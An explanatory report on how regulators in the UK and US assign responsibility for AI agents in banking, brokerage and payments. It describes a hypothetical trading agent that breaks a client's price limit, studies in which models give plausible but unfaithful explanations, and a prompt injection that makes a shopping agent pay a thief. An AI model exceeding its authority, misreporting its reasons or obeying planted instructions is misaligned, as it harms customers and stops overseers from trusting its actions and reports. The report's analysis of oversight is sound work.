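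A similar rule for bank agents could require any automated system that can start a payment to have a spending limit it can't change and a tested way to shut it off. The rule would cover the OCC's rule-based agent as well as one built on a language model, and it wouldn't need amending each time the models improved. Banks would still have to choose the limits, and a poor choice could block genuine payments or allow too many false ones. Methods for testing an agent's judgement are much less settled, so there is a stronger case for leaving them to guidance.

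## Who answers for what a firm's agent does

A regulator can enforce a rule only against a person or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. It has no money that a court could order it to pay, and no licence or career to lose. A firm can switch an agent off or rewrite its instructions, but that doesn't compensate anyone. The law therefore treats the agent as something the firm uses. If the agent loses a customer's money, the customer's claim is against the firm, and a regulator may also hold particular managers to account.

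The word "agent" can mislead when applied to software. Ruppert points out in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that an agent, in the older sense, is someone authorised to act for a person or organisation. A human agent who exceeds that authority may have to pay for the damage personally. Software can't pay, so the loss falls on the firm or its customer.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada tested the limits of this principle in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, stated on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel. Moffatt applied after his flight, and Air Canada refused the reduction.

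Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a "remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. The airline had to pay him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

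The airline in this case was liable for its chatbot's answer, even though the chatbot only produced text and didn't change a booking or move any money. The borrower who paid a £3,600 mortgage fee after a chatbot told her there was none could make a similar argument. But the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and it based its ruling on negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relied on. It did not find that the chatbot had changed the airline's fare rules.

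### An order outside its instructions

Suppose a London broker uses an agent to carry out clients' orders. A pension fund asks the broker to buy 20,000 shares and pay no more than £5.00 each. The agent reads a news story suggesting that the price is about to rise, and buys all 20,000 at £5.30. The limit was in the agent's written instructions, but nobody had entered it in the order system, which would have rejected the order if they had. The broker will probably have to compensate the fund for the extra £6,000.

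Paying the fund doesn't settle whether anyone at the broker should also face a penalty. The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms, makes named people accountable for particular parts of a firm. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. The FCA can take action against one for a failure by the firm if it can prove three things:

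1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened.
3. The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

One bad price might not satisfy the first condition, because a firm with good controls can still make a mistake. The missing price check is more serious, since UK rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have controls that stop erroneous orders.

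The second condition may be awkward because the head of trading chose to use the agent but the technology department runs it. The FCA and the PRA told Parliament's Treasury Committee that firms don't need a new senior manager for AI. Many firms are therefore likely to turn to the chief operations officer, who normally answers for technology, according to Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm. But the chief operations officer may know little about clients' price limits. The broker should decide in writing, before launch, who is responsible for that check.

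The third condition depends on what the manager did. Suppose she had insisted on a price check in the order system, seen it pass its tests, and set up an alert in case anyone turned it off. If an engineer then disabled both the night before without telling her, she would have a good defence. Suppose instead she approved the agent knowing the limit was only in its instructions, and ignored two reports in May that the agent had nearly exceeded other limits. The order and the loss would be the same, but she would find it much harder to show she had acted reasonably.

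The regime's conduct rules also require senior managers to delegate their responsibilities only to an "appropriate person" and to oversee how that person carries them out. Read literally, the rule lets the head of trading assign the agent a task but not delegate her responsibility to it, because it isn't a person.

Parliament may change how the regime works. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) describes a bill, then before the House of Lords, that would remove the more prescriptive requirements from the statute. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects the regime to stay, but expects clarification of how it applies to autonomous AI.

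### The duty to supervise under FINRA Rule 3110

In the United States, FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a brokerage firm to maintain a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules. The firm must have written procedures and put a registered principal, a supervisor with a FINRA qualification, in charge of each type of business. Principals must also review the firm's transactions. The firm has final responsibility for supervision.

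The rule refers to supervising "associated persons", broadly the people who work in the firm's securities business. An AI agent isn't an associated person, but the people who approve, configure and use it usually are. The written procedures must cover the firm's types of business as well as its people, so trading is still subject to the rule when a broker gives it to software.

If the agent in the example worked for a US broker and paid $5.30 against a $5.00 limit, that order alone wouldn't prove a breach of Rule 3110, because a reasonable supervisory system can't prevent every mistake. FINRA would want to know whether the firm's procedures covered the agent, which principal supervised it, and why no check had compared its price with the client's limit. A firm whose procedures described only human traders would have trouble defending itself. FINRA could also discipline the firm for a poor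 system even if no order had gone wrong, while the UK test for senior managers requires a breach by the firm first.

### What FINRA has reported about agents

FINRA discussed agents for the first time in its 2026 oversight report, published on 9 December 2025. According to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA encourages firms exploring agents to monitor which systems and data an agent can reach, decide where a person must be involved, track the agent's actions and decisions, and restrict what it can do.

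In January 2026, Ruppert, who co-leads FINRA's work on generative AI, described six types of agent that firms were beginning to explore. Some talk with customers, write software, or automate office processes. Others investigate fraud or monitor trading for signs of manipulation and money laundering. The sixth type devises and executes trading strategies. He gave no numbers, so the list doesn't show whether trading agents are common or only being tried by one or two firms.

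Several of the risks FINRA names apply to the pension fund's order. The agent acted without a person's approval and exceeded its authority. A general-purpose model may lack the knowledge to treat a client's price limit as an instruction rather than a preference. If the broker had rewarded the agent for completing orders quickly, that could have led it to pay too much. The broker might also struggle to trace how the agent reached its decision. FINRA's remaining concerns are the misuse of sensitive data and the familiar faults of generative AI, such as bias and invented facts.

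Ruppert writes that his post creates no new requirements or interpretations of existing ones, and that FINRA's rules are meant to apply whatever technology a firm uses. But he acknowledges that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. A firm therefore has the same duty as before, but it may be harder to fulfill.

### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

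British firms have had a similar problem. The FCA's David Geale told them that individuals were "on the hook" for harm AI causes consumers, and the Treasury Committee quoted him in January 2026. The committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expected senior managers to have, according to *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), an article by the software supplier Aveni.

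On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples from its supervision, its discussions with firms and its testing programmes. The examples cover governance and accountability, operational resilience, and the treatment of consumers, including vulnerable ones. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that the examples are meant to help firms apply existing rules. The analysis advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and to be ready with evidence.

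The FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, according to the press release in Wraight (2026), *Data Quality for AI Governance*. At the London broker, weak oversight might mean the head of trading approved the agent but never received a report on it. Accountability would be unclear if the trading and technology departments each thought the other was responsible for the price check. There would be a gap in monitoring if staff saw the agent's prices only at the end of the day.

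At the end of November the FCA outlined good and poor practice for agents. O'Hanlon reports that it considers consumer control vital.

Lawyers disagree about how much the October examples achieved. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that some expect supervisory and enforcement action over failings at more than 200 firms. But Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complained that the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects. Both could be right. Examples can show a manager what to copy, but they rarely show how much testing is enough, and she may find that out only when the FCA investigates her.

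### The verifiability gap

To defend herself, a manager needs evidence of what the agent did and how it was controlled. Han argues in an August 2026 paper that firms often give agents more authority than their evidence can support. He calls the shortfall the verifiability gap:

```
gap = verification required − verification available
(or zero, if the firm has enough)
```

A firm needs more thorough records as its agent gains authority. An agent that summarises a loan application needs only modest records because a person makes the decision. If the same agent can refuse the loan, the firm must be able to explain and defend the refusal months later. What the firm can prove depends on its records, who is checking, what standard they apply and how much has changed since the refusal.

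Han distinguishes two kinds of evidence. Explainability is a faithful link from the action back to the inputs and rules that produced it, and reproducibility is the ability to reconstruct the decision process. A firm can improve explainability by keeping better records, but reproducibility may depend on a supplier that has since replaced the model.

He tested this by giving 32 invented cases in lending, trading, money-laundering checks and portfolio management to four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus, which came out over 185 days. The second release made the same decisions as the first. The third and fourth each differed from the first in three of the 32 cases (about 9%), and the new decision was always more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy". The three cases were not the same for both releases, so an auditor could not tell from the steady overall rate which past decisions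 to recheck.

Keeping the same model isn't always enough to keep decisions the same. In 960 runs of one hosted model, one run referred a credit application for review when the others approved it. Han treats this as proof that such differences can happen, not as an estimate of how often. He then used a small model on his own computer to compare one agent with a chain of ten. Under strict settings, each arrangement made the same decisions every time, but the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. A firm that adds agents to a workflow may therefore change its lending policy without anyone deciding to.

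Consistency can also be misleading. With looser settings, the small model's decisions were more repeatable in a chain of 40 agents than in a chain of five. But the longer chain escalated all eight money-laundering cases, some of which a single agent had cleared. An auditor who measured only repeatability would have rated the longer chain as an improvement.

The experiments are limited because the cases were invented, most of the work on chains of agents used small models, and longer chains also differed in other ways, such as how much text each agent read. A more basic objection is that nobody can rerun a human trader either. Regulators have always judged traders on records of what they knew and did, so demanding an exact replay from an agent seems excessive. For the £5.30 order, a firm can prove that the agent broke the limit even if it cannot make the agent do so again. Replay matters more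 when the dispute is about why the agent chose one permitted action over another, as with a refused loan.

### What an audit trail must hold

For the pension fund's order, an audit trail that doesn't depend on the agent's own account would need to hold at least the following:

| Record | For the £5.30 order |
|---|---|
| Authority | The fund's instruction with its £5.00 limit, and the name of whoever permitted the agent to trade |
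| Identity | Which running copy of the agent placed the order, and with which credentials |
| Version | The model, its settings, its written instructions, its tools and the orchestration software at that moment |
| Inputs | The news story and share prices as the agent received them, with times |
| Steps | Every tool call with its arguments and result, including refusals, and anything passed between agents |
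| Checks and approvals | Which rules the software applied, who approved what, and what their screen showed |
| Effect | The exchange's own record of 20,000 shares at £5.30 |
| Response | When an alert went out, who stopped the agent and how the firm compensated the fund |

FINRA's oversight report suggests part of this list. According to Debevoise, the report mentions logs of prompts and outputs and a record of which model version a firm used and when. Those records alone wouldn't show that the order system had no price check. The firm should also store its records where the agent can't edit them, since an agent with write access to its own log could delete evidence by mistake or because of a prompt injection.

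Losing information between systems is a particular problem. If one agent summarises the fund's instruction for a second agent that trades, the summary might leave out the price limit. The second agent's log would then record a purchase that followed the instruction it received. Han's analysis makes the general point that later stages can't recover information lost earlier. The firm therefore has to keep a record of what each agent received and passed on.

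Complete records cost money, can slow an agent down, and create a large store of sensitive client information. A firm could reasonably keep fewer records for an agent that sorts emails than for one that trades. Ropes & Gray (2026) advises firms to be able to show how their AI governance works in practice, which a written policy can't do by itself.

### Why a model's own explanation is weak evidence

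If the broker asks the agent why it paid £5.30, the answer will be more generated text. The model has no reliable record of the calculations that led to the order, so it may give whatever reason best fits the conversation, such as "The price was rising quickly, and completing the order was in the client's interest."

Research on language models supports this suspicion. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues pushed models towards wrong answers by making "A" the right answer to every example in the prompt. The models then wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models may produce better explanations, but a firm would still need to test an explanation before relying on it.

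Only one of Han's 960 runs gave an odd result. The model referred an application that it had approved in its other runs, and it cited one missed payment, which was a good reason for a referral. If a model can produce a good reason for either decision, an auditor can learn little about what caused the decision from the quality of the reason.

An experiment would be better evidence. The broker could run the same agent 50 times on a test system with the news story and 50 times without it. If the agent broke the limit in 20 runs with the story and none without it, the story was very probably part of the cause. The test requires the same model version and inputs, which is a practical reason to preserve them.

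An agent's explanations can still suggest what to test. People also invent reasons for what they have done, but an investigator can question a trader and compare the answers with emails and colleagues' memories. With an agent, the investigator has to rely mostly on the log of its tool calls.

### Responsibility shared with vendors

Few brokers build their own language models, so a broker's agent might use one company's model, another's orchestration software and a third's news feed, all running on a cloud provider's computers. Freeths' *FCA’s Mills Review* describes accountability between firms, senior managers, technology suppliers and model developers as increasingly complex. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) summarises the regulator's view that responsibility must clearly fall under the Senior Managers regime, even for outsourced systems.

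A manager can be held personally responsible for how a firm oversees a supplier, as a case that didn't involve AI shows. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform run by a sister company, SABIS. The platform failed, and many customers couldn't use their accounts properly. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank got enough assurance about whether SABIS was ready. A manager who accepts an AI supplier's word that its agent respects price limits could face the same criticism.

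Contracts can still divide the cost. If a bug had made the orchestration software omit the £5.00 limit, the broker might recover the £6,000 from the software's supplier, unless their contract capped or excluded such claims. The pension fund wouldn't have to wait for the outcome of that claim, because its agreement is with the broker.

The contract also determines what the broker can prove. It should require the supplier to announce changes to the model, keep old versions available for a set period, hand over logs and cooperate with the regulator. A small broker may struggle to get these terms from a very large AI company, but it can still keep its own copies of everything that passes between its systems and the supplier's, and put the price check in software it controls. Han also proposes that the firm reauthorise the agent after any material change to the model.

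Financial firms already rely on a few suppliers. Han examined 24.4 million US mortgage applications from 2019 to 2023 and found that two automated underwriting systems handled between 78% and 90% of automated credit decisions each year. The data don't show that any lender lost the ability to explain its decisions. But if many firms' agents used one model, a single update by its supplier could make all the agents' past decisions harder to reproduce. UK regulators can now directly oversee suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system, although each firm keeps its own responsibilities.

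### Can anyone supervise thousands of fast decisions?

The case for keeping the existing rules is that they have never required managers to watch every decision. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the Senior Managers regime doesn't expect managers to do everything personally. A bank's head of lending may be responsible for thousands of loans she has never seen. Rule 3110 likewise lets firms review transactions according to risk instead of examining each one in detail. Both rules also avoid having to define an agent.

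Critics reply that managers can answer for employees because they can understand them, train them and notice when they are struggling. HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports the complaint that holding managers accountable for AI they don't fully understand is unduly burdensome, and that the FCA considers it reasonable to expect them to understand it. That expectation is reasonable if it means knowing what the agent can do, how it has failed and what would stop it. Managers can't be expected to know why a model with billions of parameters produced a particular order, since even its developers often don't know.

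Speed makes the objection stronger. Suppose the broker's agent places 10,000 orders a day and ten of them break a client's price limit. A supervisor who checks 100 orders at random has only about a 10% chance of seeing any of the ten, and the trades will have gone through by the time she does, so telling her to be more careful won't help much.

But a few lines of ordinary code could compare all 10,000 prices with the clients' limits and reject the ten before they reached the exchange. The manager's job is then to make sure that the check exists, that the agent can't change it, and that someone finds out when it fails. She can do that however many orders the agent places. The existing duties therefore seem adequate for mistakes that software can detect with an exact rule, provided regulators judge managers by the controls they put in place rather than by whether they watched each trade.

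The objection is much harder to answer where good conduct depends on judgement. No simple check can establish whether a repayment plan suits a customer who has just lost her job. If an agent agrees 2,000 such plans a day and staff can properly review 50, a subtle mistake could affect many customers before anyone notices. Freshfields (2026) reports that the Mills Review expects autonomous systems to strain rules including the Senior Managers regime, and that it recommends adapting them in a "disciplined and progressive" way.

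Regulators could also blame the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little power to control. A clerk who approves 300 payments a day could easily become one, and so could a senior manager whose board refused to pay for better controls. The reasonable-steps test gives the manager some protection because the regulator must judge her by what someone in her position could have done. It protects her less if nobody knows in advance what the regulator will consider reasonable.

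Until that becomes clearer, a manager who can't reliably check an agent's judgement can limit how often the agent uses it. She could let it agree 200 repayment plans a day instead of 2,000, or have it draft the plans for staff to approve. Either limit would give up much of the saving that made the agent attractive, and a competitor with a less cautious manager might not impose one.

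## When a customer's agent moves money

A customer can also use an agent that her bank neither built nor chose. She might ask a general-purpose assistant on her phone to find a savings account with a better rate and move her money into it. The company behind the assistant may never have dealt with a financial regulator, and her bank may see only a login with the right password. The company may need a licence, depending on what the assistant does for her. If the assistant pays the wrong person, she may bear the loss, because payment law protects customers much better against theft than against mistakes made on their behalf.

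### One savings assistant at four stages

Suppose the assistant comes from a technology company with no UK financial permissions, and the customer has £10,000 in a current account that pays no interest.

She first asks how savings accounts work, and the assistant explains the difference between easy-access and fixed-term accounts. The company doesn't normally need permission to give general information like this. But if the assistant connects to her bank and shows her balances and spending in one place, the company is probably providing an account information service, which requires FCA registration or authorisation even if the assistant only reads her data.

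Next, the assistant recommends a particular bank's account. The company may not need permission to advise her, because the regulated activity of advising on investments covers shares, funds and many pensions but not ordinary cash deposits. If the assistant had recommended a stock market fund, the company would very probably need that permission. The restriction on financial promotions, however, does cover deposits. A business without authorisation generally can't invite people to take up a financial product unless an authorised firm approves the wording or an exemption applies, though the exemptions for deposits are broad.

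The assistant then fills in the application and opens the account. For a cash account, the company may still not need permission. For a fund, it would probably need permission to arrange investment deals. If the assistant applied for a loan on her behalf, the company would probably be acting as a credit broker.

Finally, the assistant moves £8,500 into the new account. If the company instructs her bank to make the payment, it is providing a payment initiation service and needs authorisation. If it collects her money and passes it on, it needs authorisation for a different payment service. It would need neither authorisation if the assistant only displayed the account details and she made the payment herself in her bank's app.

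| Stage | For a cash savings account | For an investment fund |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | Normally none, unless the assistant reads her bank data | The same |
| Recommending | Usually none for the advice, but the rules on promotions may apply | Permission to advise on investments |
| Arranging | Usually none | Permission to arrange investment deals |
| Paying in | Authorisation for payment services | The same, and perhaps permission to manage investments if the agent decides when to buy and sell |

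The rules on which companies need permission don't follow the distinction between generative and agentic systems. A company probably needs permission if its assistant recommends a fund, even though the assistant only produces text. It may not need permission for an assistant that opens a cash account, although this changes a bank's records. Even so, a company that lets its assistant act is likely to bring more of its business within the rules. Carrying on a regulated activity without permission can be a criminal offence.

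### What the FCA expects

The FCA published its approach to agentic AI on 24 November 2026. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, draws the line where an agent stops giving information and starts acting. According to Albu, the FCA is mainly concerned with agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale.

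Albu's wider list of activities that may need authorisation includes payment services, financial promotions, credit broking, financial advice and "authorised information services". The last presumably means account information services, which read a customer's balances. Promotions and advice consist of words, so a company may need permission even if its assistant never takes action.

The FCA asks technology companies and social media platforms to assess what their agents do. Some products may need authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as they change. Parliament decides which activities require authorisation, regardless of what a company calls itself. UK payment law exempts companies that supply technology to payment firms without handling the money, but the exemption expressly excludes payment initiation and account information, the two services a savings agent is most likely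 to offer.

Personal context makes it harder to tell general information from advice. If a customer has told an assistant her age, her debts and when she hopes to retire, asking "What do people usually do with a spare £10,000?" may produce an answer that is in effect advice to her. The FCA accepts that such questions can be complex. It expects AI providers to give clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of the financial information their models generate, and to back them with operational safeguards. A disclaimer alone would do little to protect a customer whose assistant had told her which fund to buy.

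Banks and other regulated firms have to prepare for the agents their customers bring. The FCA wants them to work out how they would establish:

- whether they are dealing with an agent or a person
- what the customer has consented to
- what the agent may do
- how the customer can get help if something goes wrong

A firm should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities it would take on by doing so. The FCA hasn't told firms to accept or refuse such payments. If the savings assistant asked the customer's bank to move £8,500, the bank would need to know that she had chosen this assistant and had agreed to a transfer of that size, neither of which a correct password would prove.

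The regulator can also intervene when a company offers regulated services without authorisation, and Stan says it will do so if needed to guard against scams and make sure consumers have support and redress. The FCA offers testing through its AI Lab for companies that want to comply. It also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms and policymakers, but had not set a date. It will keep reviewing agent services after launch.

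### The joint statement and the Mills Review

The FCA's page followed an October joint statement on personal AI agents from the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Besides the FCA, they are the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law; the Competition and Markets Authority; and Ofcom, the communications regulator. Their responsibilities can overlap in a single product. If the savings assistant read years of bank statements, ranked accounts by the commission each bank paid and ran inside a social media app, all four might have questions for its provider. A joint statement can make their positions more consistent, but it doesn't give any of them new powers.

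In *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026), the full text of the Mills Review, Sheldon Mills expects people to move from asking AI for information to using agents that manage their money continuously within agreed limits. UK savers hold £300 billion in low-interest accounts, and only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice. If agents moved all of that money to accounts paying two percentage points more, savers would gain £6 billion a year, much of it at their current banks' expense.

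About one in five UK adults are already open to AI making decisions for them. Around 26% trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but few realise that formal complaints and compensation routes won't apply. This is the clearest evidence in the review that the regulatory perimeter matters to ordinary customers. Someone who gets bad investment advice from an authorised adviser can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but someone who follows a chatbot's advice may not be able to.

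Mills also sees risks in the agents themselves. Whoever controls an agent may influence which products a customer sees and how they rank. If enough customers used agents that kept looking for better rates, money could constantly move between banks, which could in theory change how banks price savings. A bank that can't rely on customers leaving their deposits in place might offer lower rates on its best accounts, so the £6 billion estimate is probably too high.

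The review's seven recommendations include securing and adapting the regulatory perimeter, laying the foundations for agentic finance, and developing a public-interest AI service to help people with their finances. But Mills finds the existing framework sound overall and doesn't think anyone should rush to write rules. He also doubts that full autonomy would fit well with current regulation or with what the British public wants. The FCA's board and executives decide which recommendations to adopt.

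### A payment to the wrong seller

Suppose a customer tells a shopping agent to buy a reading lamp she has seen at a shop called Northlight. She has given the agent a payment credential that works at any shop for up to £120. The agent instead pays £110 for a similar lamp at North Lighting, a genuine but unrelated business, and she wants her money back.

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form agreed with her payment provider. She can consent in advance. If she and her bank agreed that payments with this credential would count as hers, the £110 payment is authorised, and the bank doesn't owe her a refund. Her complaint is that the agent misunderstood her, and the bank had no part in her exchange with the agent.

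The US result is much the same. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit. The lamp purchase falls outside this definition because the agent had authority to spend up to the limit and the customer received the lamp.

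She could probably still return the lamp, because UK consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days. She might also have a claim against the agent's provider, depending on the provider's terms. If the agent had paid by bank transfer and entered the wrong account number, her bank would have to make reasonable efforts to recover the money, but it wouldn't have to refund her if those efforts failed.

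If North Lighting were a fraud, the UK customer might have a better chance of recovering her money. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers, up to £85,000, when criminals trick them into making a bank transfer. The rule assumes that the criminal deceived the consumer, so it is uncertain whether it covers a customer whose agent was deceived and who knew nothing about the payment.

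Credit and debit cards also give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), an account of a banking conference. US credit card law, for instance, lets a cardholder dispute a charge for goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. That wouldn't help with the lamp, because North Lighting delivered what the agent ordered.

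At the same conference, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. There is a good case for this, because the provider can correct the fault for all its users, while the customer can only stop using the agent. But such a rule would need a reliable record of the instruction. PYMNTS points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The provider holds the conversation, but it would also be paying the claim. Customers' instructions can also be vague. If the customer had asked only for "a nice reading lamp", it would be hard to say that the agent had exceeded her instructions.

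### Access that the customer handed over

The two laws differ more when the agent goes beyond what the customer permitted. Suppose she gives the agent her bank password and a spending limit of £120, or $120 in the United States, and it spends £900 or $900.

Regulation E does not protect a consumer against transfers made by someone to whom she "furnished" the means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, she is fully liable even if that person, such as a relative or colleague, exceeds the authority she gave. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) warns that the same reasoning may apply to AI agents, leaving customers to pay for their agents' mistakes. The association represents banks, which benefit from that reading, but the reading closely follows the text of the rule.

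Arguing that software isn't a "person" under Regulation E probably wouldn't help the customer. A court could find that she gave her password to a legal person, the company that runs the agent, or that the agent was her tool and she made the payment herself. She would bear the loss either way. Her best argument might be against the company, because Regulation E can impose many of a bank's duties on it if it issued her a card or other means of access to her account without an agreement with her bank.

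UK law has no such blanket exception when the customer has handed over access. The bank has to consider whether she consented to the £900 payment. It could argue that by sharing her password she gave the agent apparent authority, meaning she made it look to the bank as if the agent could act for her. The Financial Ombudsman Service has sometimes accepted this argument when a customer gave someone else their card and PIN.

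If the argument fails, the payment is unauthorised and the bank must normally refund it, usually by the end of the next business day. The customer can lose that protection if she failed, intentionally or through gross negligence, to keep her security details safe. A bank would probably say that giving a password to an unvetted agent counts as such a failure. But the bank has to prove it, and for most online shopping even gross negligence doesn't make her liable.

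A UK customer is in a stronger position if her agent's provider is an authorised payment initiation firm. Using such a firm doesn't breach her duty to protect her details. If the agent makes an unauthorised payment, her bank refunds her first, then recovers the money from the provider if the provider was at fault.

| What happened | UK Payment Services Regulations | US Regulation E |
|---|---|---|
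| The agent paid the wrong seller within its limit | Authorised, so the bank owes no refund | Not an unauthorised transfer, so the customer bears the loss |
| The agent overspent using a password she had shared | Depends on whether she gave it apparent authority, and if not, on how she treated her password | She probably bears the loss until she tells the bank to stop the agent |
| A thief stole the password from the agent's provider and used it | Normally unauthorised, so the bank refunds her | Unauthorised, with her liability limited if she reports it in time |
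| The agent made a payment after she told the bank to stop it | Normally unauthorised | Normally unauthorised |

Prompt injection falls between the second and third rows. If a thief plants an instruction on a web page that makes the agent send him $900, the customer has given her password to the agent but has given nothing to the thief. US regulators have treated a transfer as unauthorised when a criminal tricks a consumer into revealing her password and then uses it to make the transfer. A customer could argue that taking control of her agent is much the same. The bank would reply that the transfer came from an agent she had given access to her account.

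Card customers often have more protection than the law requires. The Consumer Bankers Association points out that the US card networks have voluntarily removed cardholders' liability for unauthorised transactions and added rights to reverse payments, which merchants' fees help pay for. Agents could weaken this protection without anyone noticing. An agent that looks for the lowest price might pay through a new network, such as one based on digital tokens, with a lower fee but no way for the customer to reverse the payment. She would save a few pence on the lamp but lose her best chance of getting the £110 back.

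### Banks that block outside agents

JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and Schwab have all restricted outside AI agents since mid-October 2026, according to *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026).

Most of the public alarm goes back to one article. On 22 October, Madison Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, written for the news site Axios, that major banks were finding unauthorised agents inside customers' accounts. (She is a different Mills from the FCA's reviewer.) Her unnamed sources described some agents that contacted call centres or appeared to take actions their users hadn't asked for, and one bank official said the industry had grave concerns. Morgan Stanley, the only bank to address the claim about unauthorised agents on the record, said it hadn't observed rogue agents accessing its platforms.

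In most of the cases the article describes, customers had given an agent their username and password, which most banks' terms forbid. The reporter repeated this the next day in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Beliūnas considers the most alarming claims unverified and notes that the blocks began before the article appeared. There is good evidence that customers were sharing passwords with agents and that banks objected. The evidence that agents were acting on their own is much weaker, partly because banks, by their own admission, often couldn't tell whether a customer had directed an agent's activity.

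Banks also changed their terms. Under Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), which took effect on 24 November, the bank may treat requests through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, and it may restrict or block such tools. Customers accept the terms by continuing to use the service. On 23 November, Michelle (2026) reported in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* that major US banks were warning customers they could have to pay for agents' errors.

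Such a term may protect the bank less than it appears to. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't let consumers sign away the rights it gives them. If a transfer counts as unauthorised under Regulation E, the bank has to limit the customer's loss, whatever its agreement says. The term is more useful in doubtful cases, where it can help the bank show that the customer gave the agent authority.

Regulators have started to ask whether the terms are fair. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining banks' liability policies for agents. The next day, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was looking into whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks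 As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

### The security case for keeping agents out

A customer's password creates the same problem as an employee's login, because the savings assistant could use it to add payees, change her address or apply for a loan. The bank can't apply narrower limits to the agent if it can't tell the agent from the customer.

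Shared passwords also weaken fraud detection. Banks look for logins from unfamiliar devices and for behaviour unlike the customer's, such as typing too quickly. A legitimate agent running in a data centre may look just like a thief's program. If the bank ignores those signals to accommodate customers' agents, thieves will benefit too. A provider that stores a million customers' passwords is also a much more attractive target than any one customer.

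These arguments support blocking agents that log in with a shared password, but they are weaker against agents that identify themselves and use a separate, limited connection. Madison Mills reports that most banks have authorised read-only access for agents or are moving towards it, similar to the access they already give budgeting apps such as Quicken. Read-only access would prevent unwanted payments, but the customer would have to move the £8,500 herself.

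### The case for a right to delegate

A customer may already move her own money, and she could ask an accountant to help her do it. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask why a platform should be able to require her to press the buttons herself. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use privileges she already holds. She must be able to revoke it, and the proxy can't do anything she couldn't do herself.

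Their main argument is that a bank's power to block an agent can discourage companies from investing in one. Suppose a company could earn £10 million from a savings agent but first has to spend £6 million making it work with one bank's systems. Once the company has spent the money, the bank can threaten to block the agent unless it gets half of the £10 million. That would leave the company with £5 million, £1 million less than it spent. If the company sees this coming, it won't build the agent, even though the agent would have been worth more than it cost. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

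An unconditional right to delegate would remove the bank's threat to refuse access, but an agent's provider would spend too little on security because the bank and its other customers would bear part of the damage from any failure. Zhang and Xu therefore prefer "certified delegation". An agent that meets set standards on authorisation, security, record-keeping and revocation gets protected access, and the bank can still refuse others.

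The paper's results come from a theoretical model with illustrative numbers, and its worked cases concern online shopping and social media. The model also supports platform control where protecting identity and third parties matters most, which describes banking fairly well. But banks also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. An agent that moves deposits to whichever bank pays the most interest is bad for a bank that relies on customers not comparing rates. Beliūnas predicted that large banks would block unidentified agents, build their own and later sell access to others. By late October, he judged that they had done the first two and were negotiating the third. If the banks also set the certification standards, they could use them to exclude rivals, so a regulator or another independent body would be a better choice.

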